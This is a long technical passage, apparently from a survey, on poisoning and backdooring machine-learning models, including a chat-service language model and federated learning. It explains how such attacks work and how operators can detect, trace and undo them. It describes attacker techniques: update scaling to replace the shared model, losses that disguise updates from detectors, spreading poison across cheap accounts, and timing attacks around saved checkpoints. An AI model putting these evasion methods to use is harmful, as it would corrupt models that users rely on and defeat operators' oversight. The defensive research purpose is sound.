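In nearly all the language-model tests, a large share of the examples in the dataset were relevant to the fault. One example in ten was poisoned in the conditional backdoor experiment. The share is only one in a thousand in the chat-service case, so most flags would be false alarms, as with the TraceGuard filter.

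Suppose the company's score flags 90% of the poisoned conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 poisoned conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

These rates are fairly optimistic. In the conditional backdoor experiment, the best ranking placed 84% of the poisoned examples and 1.7% of the others in its top 500. At those rates, about 5% of the flags in the company's log would be correct.

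Account records change this. Each of the attacker's 50 accounts sent 20 poisoned conversations and should receive about 18 flags. Assume that each honest account sent five conversations and that errors are independent. The probability that at least three of the five are flagged is

10 · 0.01³ · 0.99² + 5 · 0.01⁴ · 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

About two of the 199,950 honest accounts would reach three flags by chance. The company would find all 50 of the attacker's accounts and wrongly suspect about two others, so about 96% of the accounts it suspected would be the attacker's. It would also find the 100 poisoned conversations that the score missed, because they came from the same accounts. Deleting everything from the 52 accounts would remove all the poisoned conversations and about ten honest ones.

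The attacker can defeat this by using more accounts. The table shows how many accounts reach each number of flags when the attacker splits the same 1,000 conversations among accounts in different ways.

| Accounts | Conversations each | At least 1 flag | At least 2 flags | At least 3 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of the attacker's | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 250 of the attacker's | 4 | 250 | 249 | 237 |
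| 500 of the attacker's | 2 | 495 | 405 | 0 |
| 1,000 of the attacker's | 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 199,950 honest | 5 | 9,800 | 196 | 2 |

With one conversation per account, none of the attacker's accounts can receive more than one flag, so the totals per account no longer help. If the company suspects every account with a flag, it catches 900 of the attacker's accounts and 9,800 honest ones, so again only about 8% of the accounts it suspects are the attacker's. At the 2013–14 prices for verification codes and email addresses, the additional 950 accounts would cost the attacker about $140.

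Counting flags also works less well if the errors are not independent. Even with independent errors, an honest user with 100 conversations has an 8% chance of reaching three flags. The company could instead look at the share of an account's conversations that are flagged, but an attacker could lower that share by adding harmless conversations.

### Combining attribution with provenance

Attribution gives the company an initial set of suspect conversations without requiring any information about users. Even without account records, the company could delete all 10,890 flagged conversations and retrain. That would remove 1% of its clean data and leave 100 poisoned conversations, which might be enough to make the retrained model repeat the false claim. The attacker's accounts would also stay open, so the attacker could send more poisoned conversations.

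Once there are initial suspects, provenance records let the company combine many weak, unreliable flags into strong evidence against a few accounts and find the conversations that attribution missed. Provenance alone would not have given the company a reason to suspect these accounts.

When the attacker uses 1,000 accounts, the company has to link them by something else, such as a shared device or payment card. Suppose it sorts all accounts into groups of 20 this way, and the attacker's accounts make up 50 of these groups. Each of the attacker's groups again has 20 poisoned conversations and about 18 flags. But an honest group now has 100 conversations, so about 800 of the 10,000 honest groups would reach three flags by chance. The company therefore has to set a higher threshold for larger groups. If it required eight flags, it would still find all the attacker's groups and would probably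 not suspect any honest ones.

Before acting on its suspicion, the company can retrain one model without the suspect accounts' conversations and another without the same number of randomly chosen conversations, then ask both about wags. If the false claim weakens only in the first model, the suspect accounts' conversations probably caused it. If it weakens in neither, the company may have identified the wrong accounts or too few of the right ones.

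## How federated learning is poisoned and why the source is hard to name

To trace a false answer, the company in the chat-service example can search its log or compute a gradient for every conversation. The operator of a federated learning system has no such log, and secure aggregation may hide even the clients' individual updates.

### One training round

At the start of a round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an *update*, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

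w_new = w_old + (1/m) · Σ uᵢ

Here m is the number of clients in the round and uᵢ is the update from client i. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that gives more weight to clients with more data.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2, and ten clients train it. Nine are honest, and their updates average 0.02. The tenth wants to move the weight to 5. If it sends an update of 3, the average is (9 × 0.02 + 3)/10 = 0.318, so the weight only reaches about 2.3. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends 30, the average is 3.018 and the weight becomes 5.018, so one client has in effect replaced the shared model with its own. The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates are small or cancel each other out.

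### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

An attacker can poison a client's data and let the software train on it as usual, or take control of the device and change the update directly, as in the example. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that training on false data can produce only certain updates, whereas a manipulated update can contain any numbers. But breaking into a device is much harder than feeding it false data.

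With either method, the attacker can try to make the model less accurate overall or plant a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a drop of a few percentage points in overall accuracy could go undetected for a long time, because the operator doesn't know how accurate the model would otherwise have been.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the replacement attack. In one test, 100 simulated clients trained an image classifier, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. The server selected the attacker's client only once. That client multiplied its update by 100, and the model immediately mislabelled almost all of the chosen cars. The backdoor faded as honest clients continued training, while accuracy on the main task was unaffected. Without the scaling, poisoned data failed to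 plant the backdoor in a single round.

They also trained a model to predict the next word, treating about 80,000 Reddit users as clients. An attacker with eight clients could make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word half the time, averaged over 100 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned the data needed many more clients, although the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

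A greatly enlarged update should be easy to spot if the server can see it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had the attacker train with the loss

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

where L_task measures errors on both the normal task and the backdoor, L_anomaly measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector, and α sets the balance between them. The attacker gives up some of the backdoor's strength for a less conspicuous update.

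Later papers describe drawbacks to scaling. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious weights by 5 or 10 made a backdoor only slightly more successful and lowered the model's accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacement highly effective but less realistic. Attackers can instead submit poisoned updates over many rounds, but if only one client does this, the other clients' training may gradually erase the backdoor.

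### Water labelled as dry road

In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) tested an attack that needs only false labels. They simulated 100 vehicles that learn to classify photographs of road surfaces, so a car can adjust its speed and traction control before it reaches a hazard. In each of 60 rounds, the server picked 20 vehicles and gave their updates equal weight, to stop attackers from gaining influence by overstating how much data they had. Thirty of the vehicles were malicious and relabelled their photographs of water as dry road.

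For EfficientNet-B1, one of the models tested, the attack reduced the share of water images recognised correctly from 75.7% to 38.1% and raised the share mistaken for dry road from 3.4% to 33.0%. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 80.5%, which understates the danger to a driver. The attack has no hidden trigger, so an operator with a few labelled photographs could detect it by checking accuracy on each type of surface separately.

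### How many clients an attacker can control

An attacker could plausibly control 30% of the clients in a small system but not in a very large one. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two Google researchers, found that earlier studies of attacks on a model's overall performance assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of clients. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% of clients realistic for attacks that poison data and 0.01% for attacks that manipulate updates.

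At those rates, the attacks did limited damage even when the server simply averaged the clients' updates. Accuracy on a standard image dataset fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with manipulated updates. Manipulated updates lowered accuracy more on a dataset of shopping records, from 85.4% to 76.4%. When the server used a more robust rule, such as a limit on the size of each update, attackers who controlled 1% of the clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests.

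Plain averaging held up because the server rarely selected a malicious client. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and 50 take part in each round, only about one round in 200 includes one. But Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems can use up to 5,000 clients per round, and then about 39% of rounds would include one. The limit on update size is therefore more reassuring than the result for plain averaging.

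The study also leaves out backdoors, which can require very few compromised clients. The eight clients in the word-prediction attack were 0.01% of the total, the rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for manipulated updates.

They also assume that the operator can keep fake clients out. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, examined what happens when it can't. They assumed that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and use it as a fake client, but that only one hijacked device in 100 has the target app and real data, so a genuine client costs $100. In the following tests, 1,000 clients trained an image classifier and the attacker tried to reduce its accuracy.

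The server combined the updates in one of four ways. The *median* takes the middle value for each weight, and the *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. *Multi-Krum* averages only the updates that lie closest to the others, and the *size limit* shrinks large updates before averaging. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Rule | No attack | 112 fake clients ($112) | 1 genuine and 110 fake ($111) | 100 genuine ($10,000) |
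|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1% | 49.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 82.1% | 48.2% | 34.2% |
| Size limit | 78.9% | 52.5% | 49.5% | 41.7% |

Multi-Krum rejected fake clients that had no real data. But an attacker who hijacked a single client could use its images to generate similar ones, then use those to craft more convincing updates. This attack was almost as damaging as one that cost 90 times as much. The researchers also helped Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean by telling the server exactly how many malicious clients were in each round, which a real operator would not know.

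The damage varied greatly between tasks. On a handwriting dataset with 3,400 clients, 378 fake clients lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points when the server used median aggregation. The attacks are cheap only if the system is small. An attacker would need about 111 million fake clients to make up 10% of a system with a billion genuine ones, which would cost $111 million at the same price per client. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that services such as Gboard have defences against fake clients, so their results mainly concern smaller systems that are easy to join. All of these attacks were simulated, so they don't show how often anyone attempts one in practice.

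### How secure aggregation hides an update

Operators have a good reason not to look at individual updates. In a keyboard model, for example, some weights change only if the user has typed a particular word, so an update can reveal which words someone used. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a method that gives the server only the sum:

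1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or *mask*, for every weight. The server passes messages between them but does not learn the masks.
2. Each client also picks a private mask. It splits the secrets behind its masks into encrypted shares and distributes them among the other clients, so that a large enough group can reconstruct a secret but a smaller one learns nothing.
3. In each pair, one client adds the shared mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Both also add their private masks, then send the results to the server.
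4. The server adds up everything it receives, and the shared masks cancel out.
5. The remaining clients supply shares that let the server remove the private masks. If a client has dropped out, they instead supply the shares needed to remove its leftover shared masks.

The private masks protect clients whose updates arrive late. Without these masks, the server could declare a client missing, obtain the secrets behind its shared masks and then unmask its update when it arrived. Honest clients never reveal shares of both kinds of mask for the same client.

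Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 40, and numbers wrap round at 100, so that 148 becomes 48. Leave out the private masks, and let the shared masks be 61 for A and B, 27 for A and C, and 84 for B and C. Then

A sends 3 + 61 + 27 = 91

B sends 5 − 61 + 84 = 28

C sends 40 − 27 − 84 = −71, which becomes 29

The three messages add up to 148, which is 48 modulo 100, the correct sum of 3, 5 and 40. But the server receives C's unusually large update of 40 as 29, which looks no more suspicious than A's 91.

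The operator can still record which clients took part and how the model changed. If a fault appears after a round with 1,000 clients, that record doesn't show which of them caused it. Storing a hash of each message doesn't help, because the masks make even identical updates look different. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that the server can't tell whether a round included a malicious model or who sent it. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may not have suitable data for testing the combined model.

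If the chat service used federated learning, the attacker's 50 accounts would be 0.025% of its 200,000 clients. With 1,000 clients per round, about 22% of rounds would include at least one of the attacker's accounts. Comparing the client lists from several affected rounds could narrow the search, but the operator would first have to identify those rounds.

### Controls that preserve privacy

A size limit replaces each update u with

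u · min(1, τ/‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the update's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and τ is the limit. With a limit of 0.1 in the one-weight example, the malicious client could move the weight by at most 0.01 per round. An attacker can adapt by training the backdoor within the limit, as *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes. Mozaffari and colleagues also found that honest updates shrank late in training while malicious ones stayed at the limit, which gave the attacker more influence.

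A tighter limit reduces the damage from an attack but makes the model less accurate when there is no attack. Without one, the image classifier reached 83.7% accuracy with a limit of 2.0 and 78.9% with a limit of 0.5. When 10% of the clients were hijacked, accuracy fell by 73.7 points under the looser limit and 37.1 points under the tighter one.

Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure individual updates, so it has to rely on the clients' software to apply the limit. An attacker who controls a device can turn the limit off. A client could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is small enough. This would block the update of 30 in the example, but not one correctly computed from photographs with false labels. A phone would also have to do extra computation to produce a proof for millions of weights.

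The server could also run secure aggregation in smaller groups. With 50 groups of 20 instead of one group of 1,000, a suspicious total would leave only 20 suspects. However, each honest person's update would be mixed with only 19 others, making it easier to infer something about their data.

*Trusted hardware* avoids some of this conflict. It hides a running program's data, prevents outside interference and can prove to a remote party which program is running, according to *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025). In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues propose running the server's computations on such hardware and publishing the source code, so that outsiders can check what happens to the data. They note that cryptographic aggregation is hard to scale and vulnerable to Sybil attacks.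 For example, a dishonest server could fill a round with clients it controls, then subtract their updates from the sum to reveal the one honest client's update.

A program on trusted hardware could, in principle, inspect each update, reject suspicious ones and keep a sealed record of who sent what, without showing any of it to the operator. That would preserve the evidence needed to trace a poisoned update to its sender. But Eichner and colleagues designed their system to protect privacy, and keeping individual updates would conflict with the usual promise to combine them immediately and discard them.

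Companies mostly use the privacy protections. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, October 2024) reports that Google used secure aggregation to train language models for Gboard and text-selection models for Android, with thousands of clients per round. More than thirty Gboard models also had *differential privacy*, which limits each user's influence and adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that this kind of protection partly reduces their attack's effect but also makes the model somewhat less accurate. Daly and colleagues presented trusted hardware as a way forward and said that it was still difficult to verify what clients had done. Their systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, so this experience does not yet extend to large chat models.

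### Honest clients that look malicious

Even a server that sees every update may struggle to tell an attack from unusual but honest data. Suppose nine vehicles send updates for one weight. Six have driven only on dry roads and send 0, while three have driven through snow and send 0.9. The average is 0.3, but the median is 0, so a server that uses the median ignores the updates from snow. A detector that looks for outliers would flag the three vehicles that sent them, even though their data is the most useful.

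Some robust rules therefore reduce accuracy even without an attack. When Shejwalkar and colleagues gave clients different mixtures of images, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy. *Krum*, which keeps only the single update closest to the others, reached 46.9%. Rules that use more of the updates lost much less accuracy. The median reached 84.2% and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%.

Krum can also help the attacker. In the road experiment, it raised the share of water images that EfficientNet-B1 misclassified as dry road from 33.0% to 69.3%. This is probably because the malicious vehicles had all changed their labels in the same way, so their updates resembled each other, while the honest vehicles' updates varied with where they had driven.

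Liu and Papadimitratos's defence, FedTrident, uses this similarity. It examines only the weights that feed directly into the outputs for the two road types that the attack seems to involve, sorts the vehicles into two groups and treats the more tightly clustered group as malicious. Because honest vehicles sometimes look suspicious, it excludes a vehicle only after repeated detections. It then subtracts that vehicle's past updates from the model. With FedTrident, the model mistook 3.9% of water images for dry road, close to the 3.4% without an attack. The method could wrongly flag honest vehicles if many of them came from one town and sent similar updates. It also requires the server to see each vehicle's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

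## Tracing and removing malicious clients in federated learning

FedTrident and similar defences examine updates during training. If an attack gets past them, the operator may learn of it only when the finished model makes a strange mistake. If the server discarded each update after averaging it, the operator then has no updates to investigate. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes FLForensics, a 2024 method that traces one such mistake back to the clients that caused it. The method requires the server to keep some of the updates.

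### Two scores for every client

Suppose vehicles train a shared model to recognise road surfaces, and an attacker's vehicles teach it to label any photograph that contains a certain sticker as dry road. After release, the model gives the label y, "dry road", to a photograph x of a wet road with the sticker, and someone reports the error. In some training rounds t, called *checkpoints*, the server saved the shared model w_t and the update uᵢ,t from each client i.

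The loss L(x, y; w) is low when a model with weights w is confident in the wrong label. If the server had applied only client i's update in round t, with step size α_t, the loss would have changed by roughly α_t · ∇L(x, y; w_t) · uᵢ,t. The client's score adds up these changes over the saved rounds in which it took part, with the sign reversed:

sᵢ = − Σ α_t · ∇L(x, y; w_t) · uᵢ,t

A positive score means the client's updates made the mistake more likely. The formula resembles TracIn, but uses a client's whole update instead of one example's gradient. In the experiments, the researchers first scaled every update to the same length so that differences in size between clients and rounds would not dominate the scores.

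This score alone would also incriminate some honest clients. A vehicle that has driven only on dry roads sends updates that push the model towards "dry road" for almost any picture, including the one with the sticker. The server therefore calculates a second score with the same label y but a different input x′, which can be an image of random noise:

s′ᵢ = − Σ α_t · ∇L(x′, y; w_t) · uᵢ,t

The dry-road vehicle makes "dry road" more likely for the noise as well, so both its scores are high. The attacker's updates mainly affect pictures with the sticker, so its first score is high and its second is low. Honest vehicles with few photographs of dry roads have low scores on both.

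The server then divides each score by its range across all clients, so that both scores count equally, and groups clients with similar pairs of scores. It uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not require the number of groups to be set in advance. The server treats a cluster as suspect if its average first score is positive. It then divides the total of the second scores by the total of the first, both for each suspect cluster and for all suspect clusters combined. It flags a suspect cluster if its ratio is no higher than the combined ratio, and applies the same limit to clients that fit into no cluster.

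For example, suppose 20 malicious vehicles have average scores of 10 and 1, and 10 honest dry-road vehicles have averages of 8 and 12. The clusters' ratios are 0.1 and 1.5. The joint ratio is (20 · 1 + 10 · 12) / (20 · 10 + 10 · 8) = 0.5, so the server flags only the malicious vehicles.

The joint ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster always falls at or below it. FLForensics will therefore label some clients malicious even when the reported mistake was an ordinary error. To prevent this, the researchers propose that the server first check the ratios and treat the mistake as ordinary if every suspect cluster's ratio is between 0.2 and 5. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 mistakes caused by an attack and 49 of 50 with other causes.

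### How often FLForensics accuses the right clients

The researchers tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Two of the three attacks planted triggers, and one of these used updates calculated to evade detection. The third mislabeled unusual examples without using a trigger. In 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack, FLForensics identified every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. The table shows the other four.

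| Data and attack | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, unusual examples | 10% | 0% |
| Tweets, trigger | 0% | 2.5% |
| Tweets, unusual examples | 0% | 3.8% |
| Photographs of fruit, unusual examples | 12.5% | 3.1% |

Without the second score, the method flagged between 10% and 16% of honest clients as malicious in 13 of the 15 tests. The study also tested FLDetector, which looks during training for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. It missed every malicious client in all five tests of the evasive attack.

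These results come from small systems, and false accusations would be a bigger problem in a large one. If a method has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each honest client, it has a 45% chance of wrongly accusing none in a test with 80 of them. In a federated version of the chat-service example, the same rate would produce about 2,000 false accusations alongside the attacker's 50 accounts. The researchers also made at least 10% of clients malicious in every test because their attacks did not work with fewer. Other backdoors need only a tiny fraction of that share.

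The researchers prove that the two scores separate malicious from honest clients, but they assume that in every saved round, a malicious update lowers the loss on the attacker's input at least as much as any honest update does. This assumption is close to the conclusion, and an attacker can break it by behaving honestly some of the time. The researchers tested several such strategies on the small photographs.

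| Attacker's strategy | Attack success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack in every fifth round | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack in every tenth round | 12% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Attack in each round with 50% probability | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Attack in each round with 20% probability | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Put the trigger in random places | 10% | 30% | 0% |
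| Use a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

In these tests, the attacker could hide many clients only by making the attack much weaker. The method is also risky to use when there is no working backdoor to trace. In the last row, which shows such a case, it flagged ten honest clients and none of the malicious ones.

FLForensics does not work against attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. These attacks do not target a particular input, so a reported error is no more closely tied to the attacker than the random noise is.

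### Tracing poison in encrypted data

Some organisations, such as hospitals, want to train a joint model without revealing their data to anyone. With *secure multi-party computation*, each data owner splits its data into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. The servers jointly train the model on the shares, and cannot read the data unless enough of them collude. Unlike in federated learning, the data leaves its owner, but only as shares.

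Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for such systems. It compares the gradient of each training example z with the gradient of the reported mistake q at several saved models:

c(z) = Σ η_t · cos( ∇L(z, w_t), ∇L(q, w_t) )

Here η_t is the step size, and the cosine measures how closely the directions of two gradients match, regardless of their length. An owner's score is the average of its k highest values of c. Averaging over all of an owner's examples would hide a small amount of poison. If an owner has 5,000 examples, 32 of which are poisoned and score 0.5 while the rest score about 0, the overall average is 0.003, but the average of the top 32 is 0.5. Setting k to 32 worked well against several attacks. Values below 16 made the method less reliable on one image collection, and large values let ordinary examples outweigh the poison.

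Storing every example's full gradient would take far too much space, so UTrace keeps only the gradients of the model's last layer or two. It then shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix G of random numbers. If the developer scales G correctly, (Gu) · (Gv) equals u · v on average for any two gradients u and v, so the shortened gradients still show roughly how similar the originals are. The servers calculate and store the gradients and scores in protected form, and the investigator sees scores for owners but not for individual examples.

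Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten attacks on two image collections, a set of film reviews and a set of malware files. Most tests had ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. They compared UTrace with a method that uses a faster approximation of retraining to remove each owner's data in turn and check whether the mistake disappears. For both methods, they set the accusation threshold so that about 0.1% of honest owners would exceed it after an ordinary mistake. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method found on one of the image collections.

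| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | Removal, one | UTrace, four | Removal, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Patch with shifted and noisy labels | 99.8% | 0.6% | 90.0% | 0.2% |
| False labels for one kind of image | 72.2% | 92.1% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Faint changes aimed at one image | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint changes with a hidden trigger | 35.3% | 79.4% | 0.2% | 9.4% |

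Rose and colleagues designed the second attack to defeat removal. UTrace also did much better than removal on a backdoor in film reviews (81% against 5%) and one in malware files (98% against 6%). Neither method was reliable against faint changes that left the labels correct. Even there, in the tests of the fourth attack, the owner with the highest UTrace score was always malicious, although when four owners were malicious, none of them exceeded the threshold. An investigator could therefore use the ranking to decide whom to examine first, without accusing anyone yet.

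The encryption makes all of this slow. On a fast local network, preparing the records for the image collection took 374 hours, about half as long as the removal method took. Tracing one mistake then took under a minute on that network and almost two hours over a simulated long-distance connection. These times assume that the servers follow the protocol. Protecting against servers that deviate from it made the preparation take almost four times as long.

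### When two owners hold the same poison

Testing one source at a time would clear all 50 of the attacker's chat accounts, and it can fail even with two malicious owners. Suppose there are eight honest owners and two malicious ones who hold identical poisoned data. If L_h is the average loss on the honest data and L_p the loss on the poisoned data, training minimises

0.8 · L_h + 0.2 · L_p

The trigger never appears in the honest data, so a large model can learn both sets without any conflict. In other words, some weights make L_h and L_p as low as they can be at the same time. Now the investigator removes one malicious owner and retrains. Training then minimises

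(8/9) · L_h + (1/9) · L_p

The same weights are still optimal, because they minimise both parts of the sum and only the proportions have changed. The new model therefore has the same backdoor, which disappears only when the investigator removes both owners at once, so that L_p drops out of the sum. Rose and colleagues prove this for any proportions above zero, assuming that training finds the lowest possible loss.

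More accurate unlearning therefore does not help. The fast imitation of retraining in the table found all four owners in the patch attack because, unlike real retraining, it trains the model to be unsure about the removed data. UTrace avoids the problem by comparing each example with the mistake at fixed weights, so the score doesn't depend on how many other owners hold a copy.

### What it costs to keep the updates

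A model with 10 million parameters takes up 40 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and so does each update. If 100 clients take part in each round, the server receives 4 gigabytes of updates per round and 4 terabytes over 1,000 rounds. Saving the updates from only every tenth round reduces the total to 400 gigabytes. Saving the shared models as well adds about 1%.

FLForensics needed much less storage in its tests because the models were small. Saving 150 of the 1,500 training rounds took 15 gigabytes in the test on small photographs. The results were still perfect with 50 saved rounds, but with ten the method flagged 3.8% of honest clients as malicious.

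However, every client took part in every round of those tests. In a large system, a malicious client may take part only in rounds that the server does not save. If the server saves one round in ten, a client that takes part in j rounds at random times leaves no saved update with probability 0.9ʲ, which is 90% for one round, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. An attacker who replaces the model in a single round, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, would usually escape. FLForensics worked when the server selected only a tenth of the clients in each round, but the server saved every round in that test.

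An attacker who knows the schedule could also behave honestly in the rounds that the server saves. The test with attacks in every fifth round does not rule this out. If both schedules started in the same round, the attackers were active in every round that the server saved. Choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping the choice secret would make this kind of evasion harder. Rose and colleagues also warn that, with sparse saving, the model may learn the attack between two checkpoints or very late in training.

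The server could instead save a short summary of every update. The FLForensics score depends only on products of updates and gradients, and random matrices like those in UTrace roughly preserve these products. With 1,000 numbers per update, all 100,000 updates in the example would fit in 400 megabytes. Neither paper tests this combination, and the approximation might hide small differences between clients.

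If someone breaks into the server after training, a history of full updates also exposes updates from earlier rounds that the server would otherwise have discarded, so the operator should set a date for deleting the history.

### Estimating what honest clients would have sent

Once the server has a list of malicious clients, it can exclude them and train a new model from scratch, but the honest clients, which may be phones, must then repeat the whole training process. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the server instead do most of the work by estimating the updates that honest clients would send.

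The server can't simply reuse the old updates, because the clients calculated them for a poisoned model. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the new model was little better than random guessing. FedRecover corrects each old update for the difference between the old model and the new one:

g_new ≈ g_old + H · (w_new − w_old)

Here g is the gradient that an honest client sends, w is the shared model in that round, and H is the client's Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. H is too large to calculate, so the server uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the product from a few rounds in which the server knows both the old and new gradients.

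Suppose a model has a single weight w and a client's loss is (w − 3)², so its gradient is 2(w − 3). In one round the old model had w = 6 and the client sent 6. When the server asks the same client again at w = 4, it sends 2. The gradient fell by 4 while the weight fell by 2, so H = 4/2 = 2. In a later round the old weight was 5 and the client sent 4, while the new weight is 3.5. The server estimates 4 + 2 · (3.5 − 5) = 1, which is what the client would have sent. In a neural network H changes with the weights, so the estimates contain errors that accumulate.

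FedRecover therefore collects real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also collects a real update from a client whenever the estimate for that client contains an unusually large number. The fixed schedule covers 222 rounds of a 2,000-round run, or 11%.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. Retraining and FedRecover both reduced its success rate to 1% and misclassified 7% of ordinary images, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients than retraining. FedRecover was also about as accurate as retraining in most tests where the list of malicious clients was incomplete or included honest ones. The main exception occurred when client updates were combined by plain averaging and the list missed at least 40% of the malicious clients.

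FedRecover's weakness is that it must store the honest clients' updates from every round, so the 400 gigabytes that would be enough for FLForensics are not enough for FedRecover. Cao and colleagues used up to 200 gigabytes in their tests. They estimated that a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would require about 100 terabytes even with a small image model.

### Repairing the model with a short history

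Two later methods start from the poisoned model and keep only recent updates. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, use the client models from the last round before the repair. The server averages the malicious clients' models and, separately, the honest clients' models. For each weight, it then calculates

(malicious average − honest average)² · |shared weight|

The result is large for weights that are important to the model and on which the two groups disagree. The server sets the highest-ranked weights in each main layer to zero, typically 3% to 12% of the layer's weights, and the honest clients train the model for a few more rounds to repair the damage.

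In backdoor tests with 5 to 20 clients, of whom 30% to 45% were malicious, the backdoor worked 73% to 93% of the time before the repair and 2% to 5% afterwards. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The honest clients needed one to three extra rounds for the repair, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining. When the server removed an honest client by mistake, the model's accuracy on test data hardly changed, and it still recognised at least 80% of that client's own examples.

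Romandini and colleagues report results for the share of weights that worked best in each test. They give a rule for choosing this share in advance, based on how similar the clients' data is, and the best values were usually close to the rule's. A more serious limitation is that the malicious clients must have taken part in the last round. This is reasonable if the server detects them during training. But if a user reports the fault weeks later, the last round of a large system may not have included any malicious clients, and the server would have nothing to compare.

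Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) present FAUN in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates, then adds the small change that would make the average most harmful on a small set of clean data. It subtracts the result from the model in each of the first ten repair rounds while the honest clients continue training. In the remaining rounds, only the honest clients' training changes the model.

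This step is meant to cancel the malicious clients' influence, but the published equations don't clearly do this. In ordinary training the server also subtracts the clients' gradients, so subtracting the malicious ones again would repeat their effect. The step might work mainly by disrupting what the model has learned, after which the honest clients restore the useful part.

In experiments on handwritten digits, with six malicious clients among 20, FAUN reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 0.5% and kept accuracy at 97.3%, compared with 97.8% after retraining. The backdoor still worked 1.3% of the time on small photographs and 2.7% on news articles. On the digits, FAUN took 124 seconds and 50 rounds, while retraining took 406 seconds and 200 rounds.

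In the same comparison, FedRecover took 744 seconds, longer than retraining, and reached only 90.4% accuracy. Its design partly explains the time, because it reduces the clients' work by giving more to the server. The low accuracy conflicts with the results of Cao and colleagues, possibly because Zhao and colleagues had each client go through its data five times per round. Each client's update then combines many gradients calculated at different weights, and the correction formula fits such updates less well.

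The table compares the methods. The storage figures assume 100 clients per round and a model with 10 million parameters. They include updates from all clients, since any client could later turn out to be malicious.

| | FedRecover | FedUP | FAUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored updates | Every round, 4 terabytes | Last round, 4 gigabytes | Last ten rounds, 40 gigabytes |
| Other data needed | All earlier shared models | Latest shared model | Small set of clean data |
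| Help from honest clients | About 11% of the original rounds | 1 to 3 rounds | 50 rounds, against 200 for retraining |
| Ordinary accuracy | Same as retraining, or 7 points lower in FAUN's test | Up to 2 points lower than before the repair | 0.1 to 0.5 points lower than retraining |
| Remaining backdoor success | 0.5% to 1% | 2% to 5% | 0.5% to 2.7% |

The accuracy and backdoor figures come from different models and datasets, so small differences between the columns mean little. FedUP is the most practical choice when the server detects an attack as it happens. FedRecover is better suited to an attack discovered late, if the operator has kept the whole history. It starts again from the initial model, so it doesn't matter when the malicious clients last took part.

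### Poisoning the recovery

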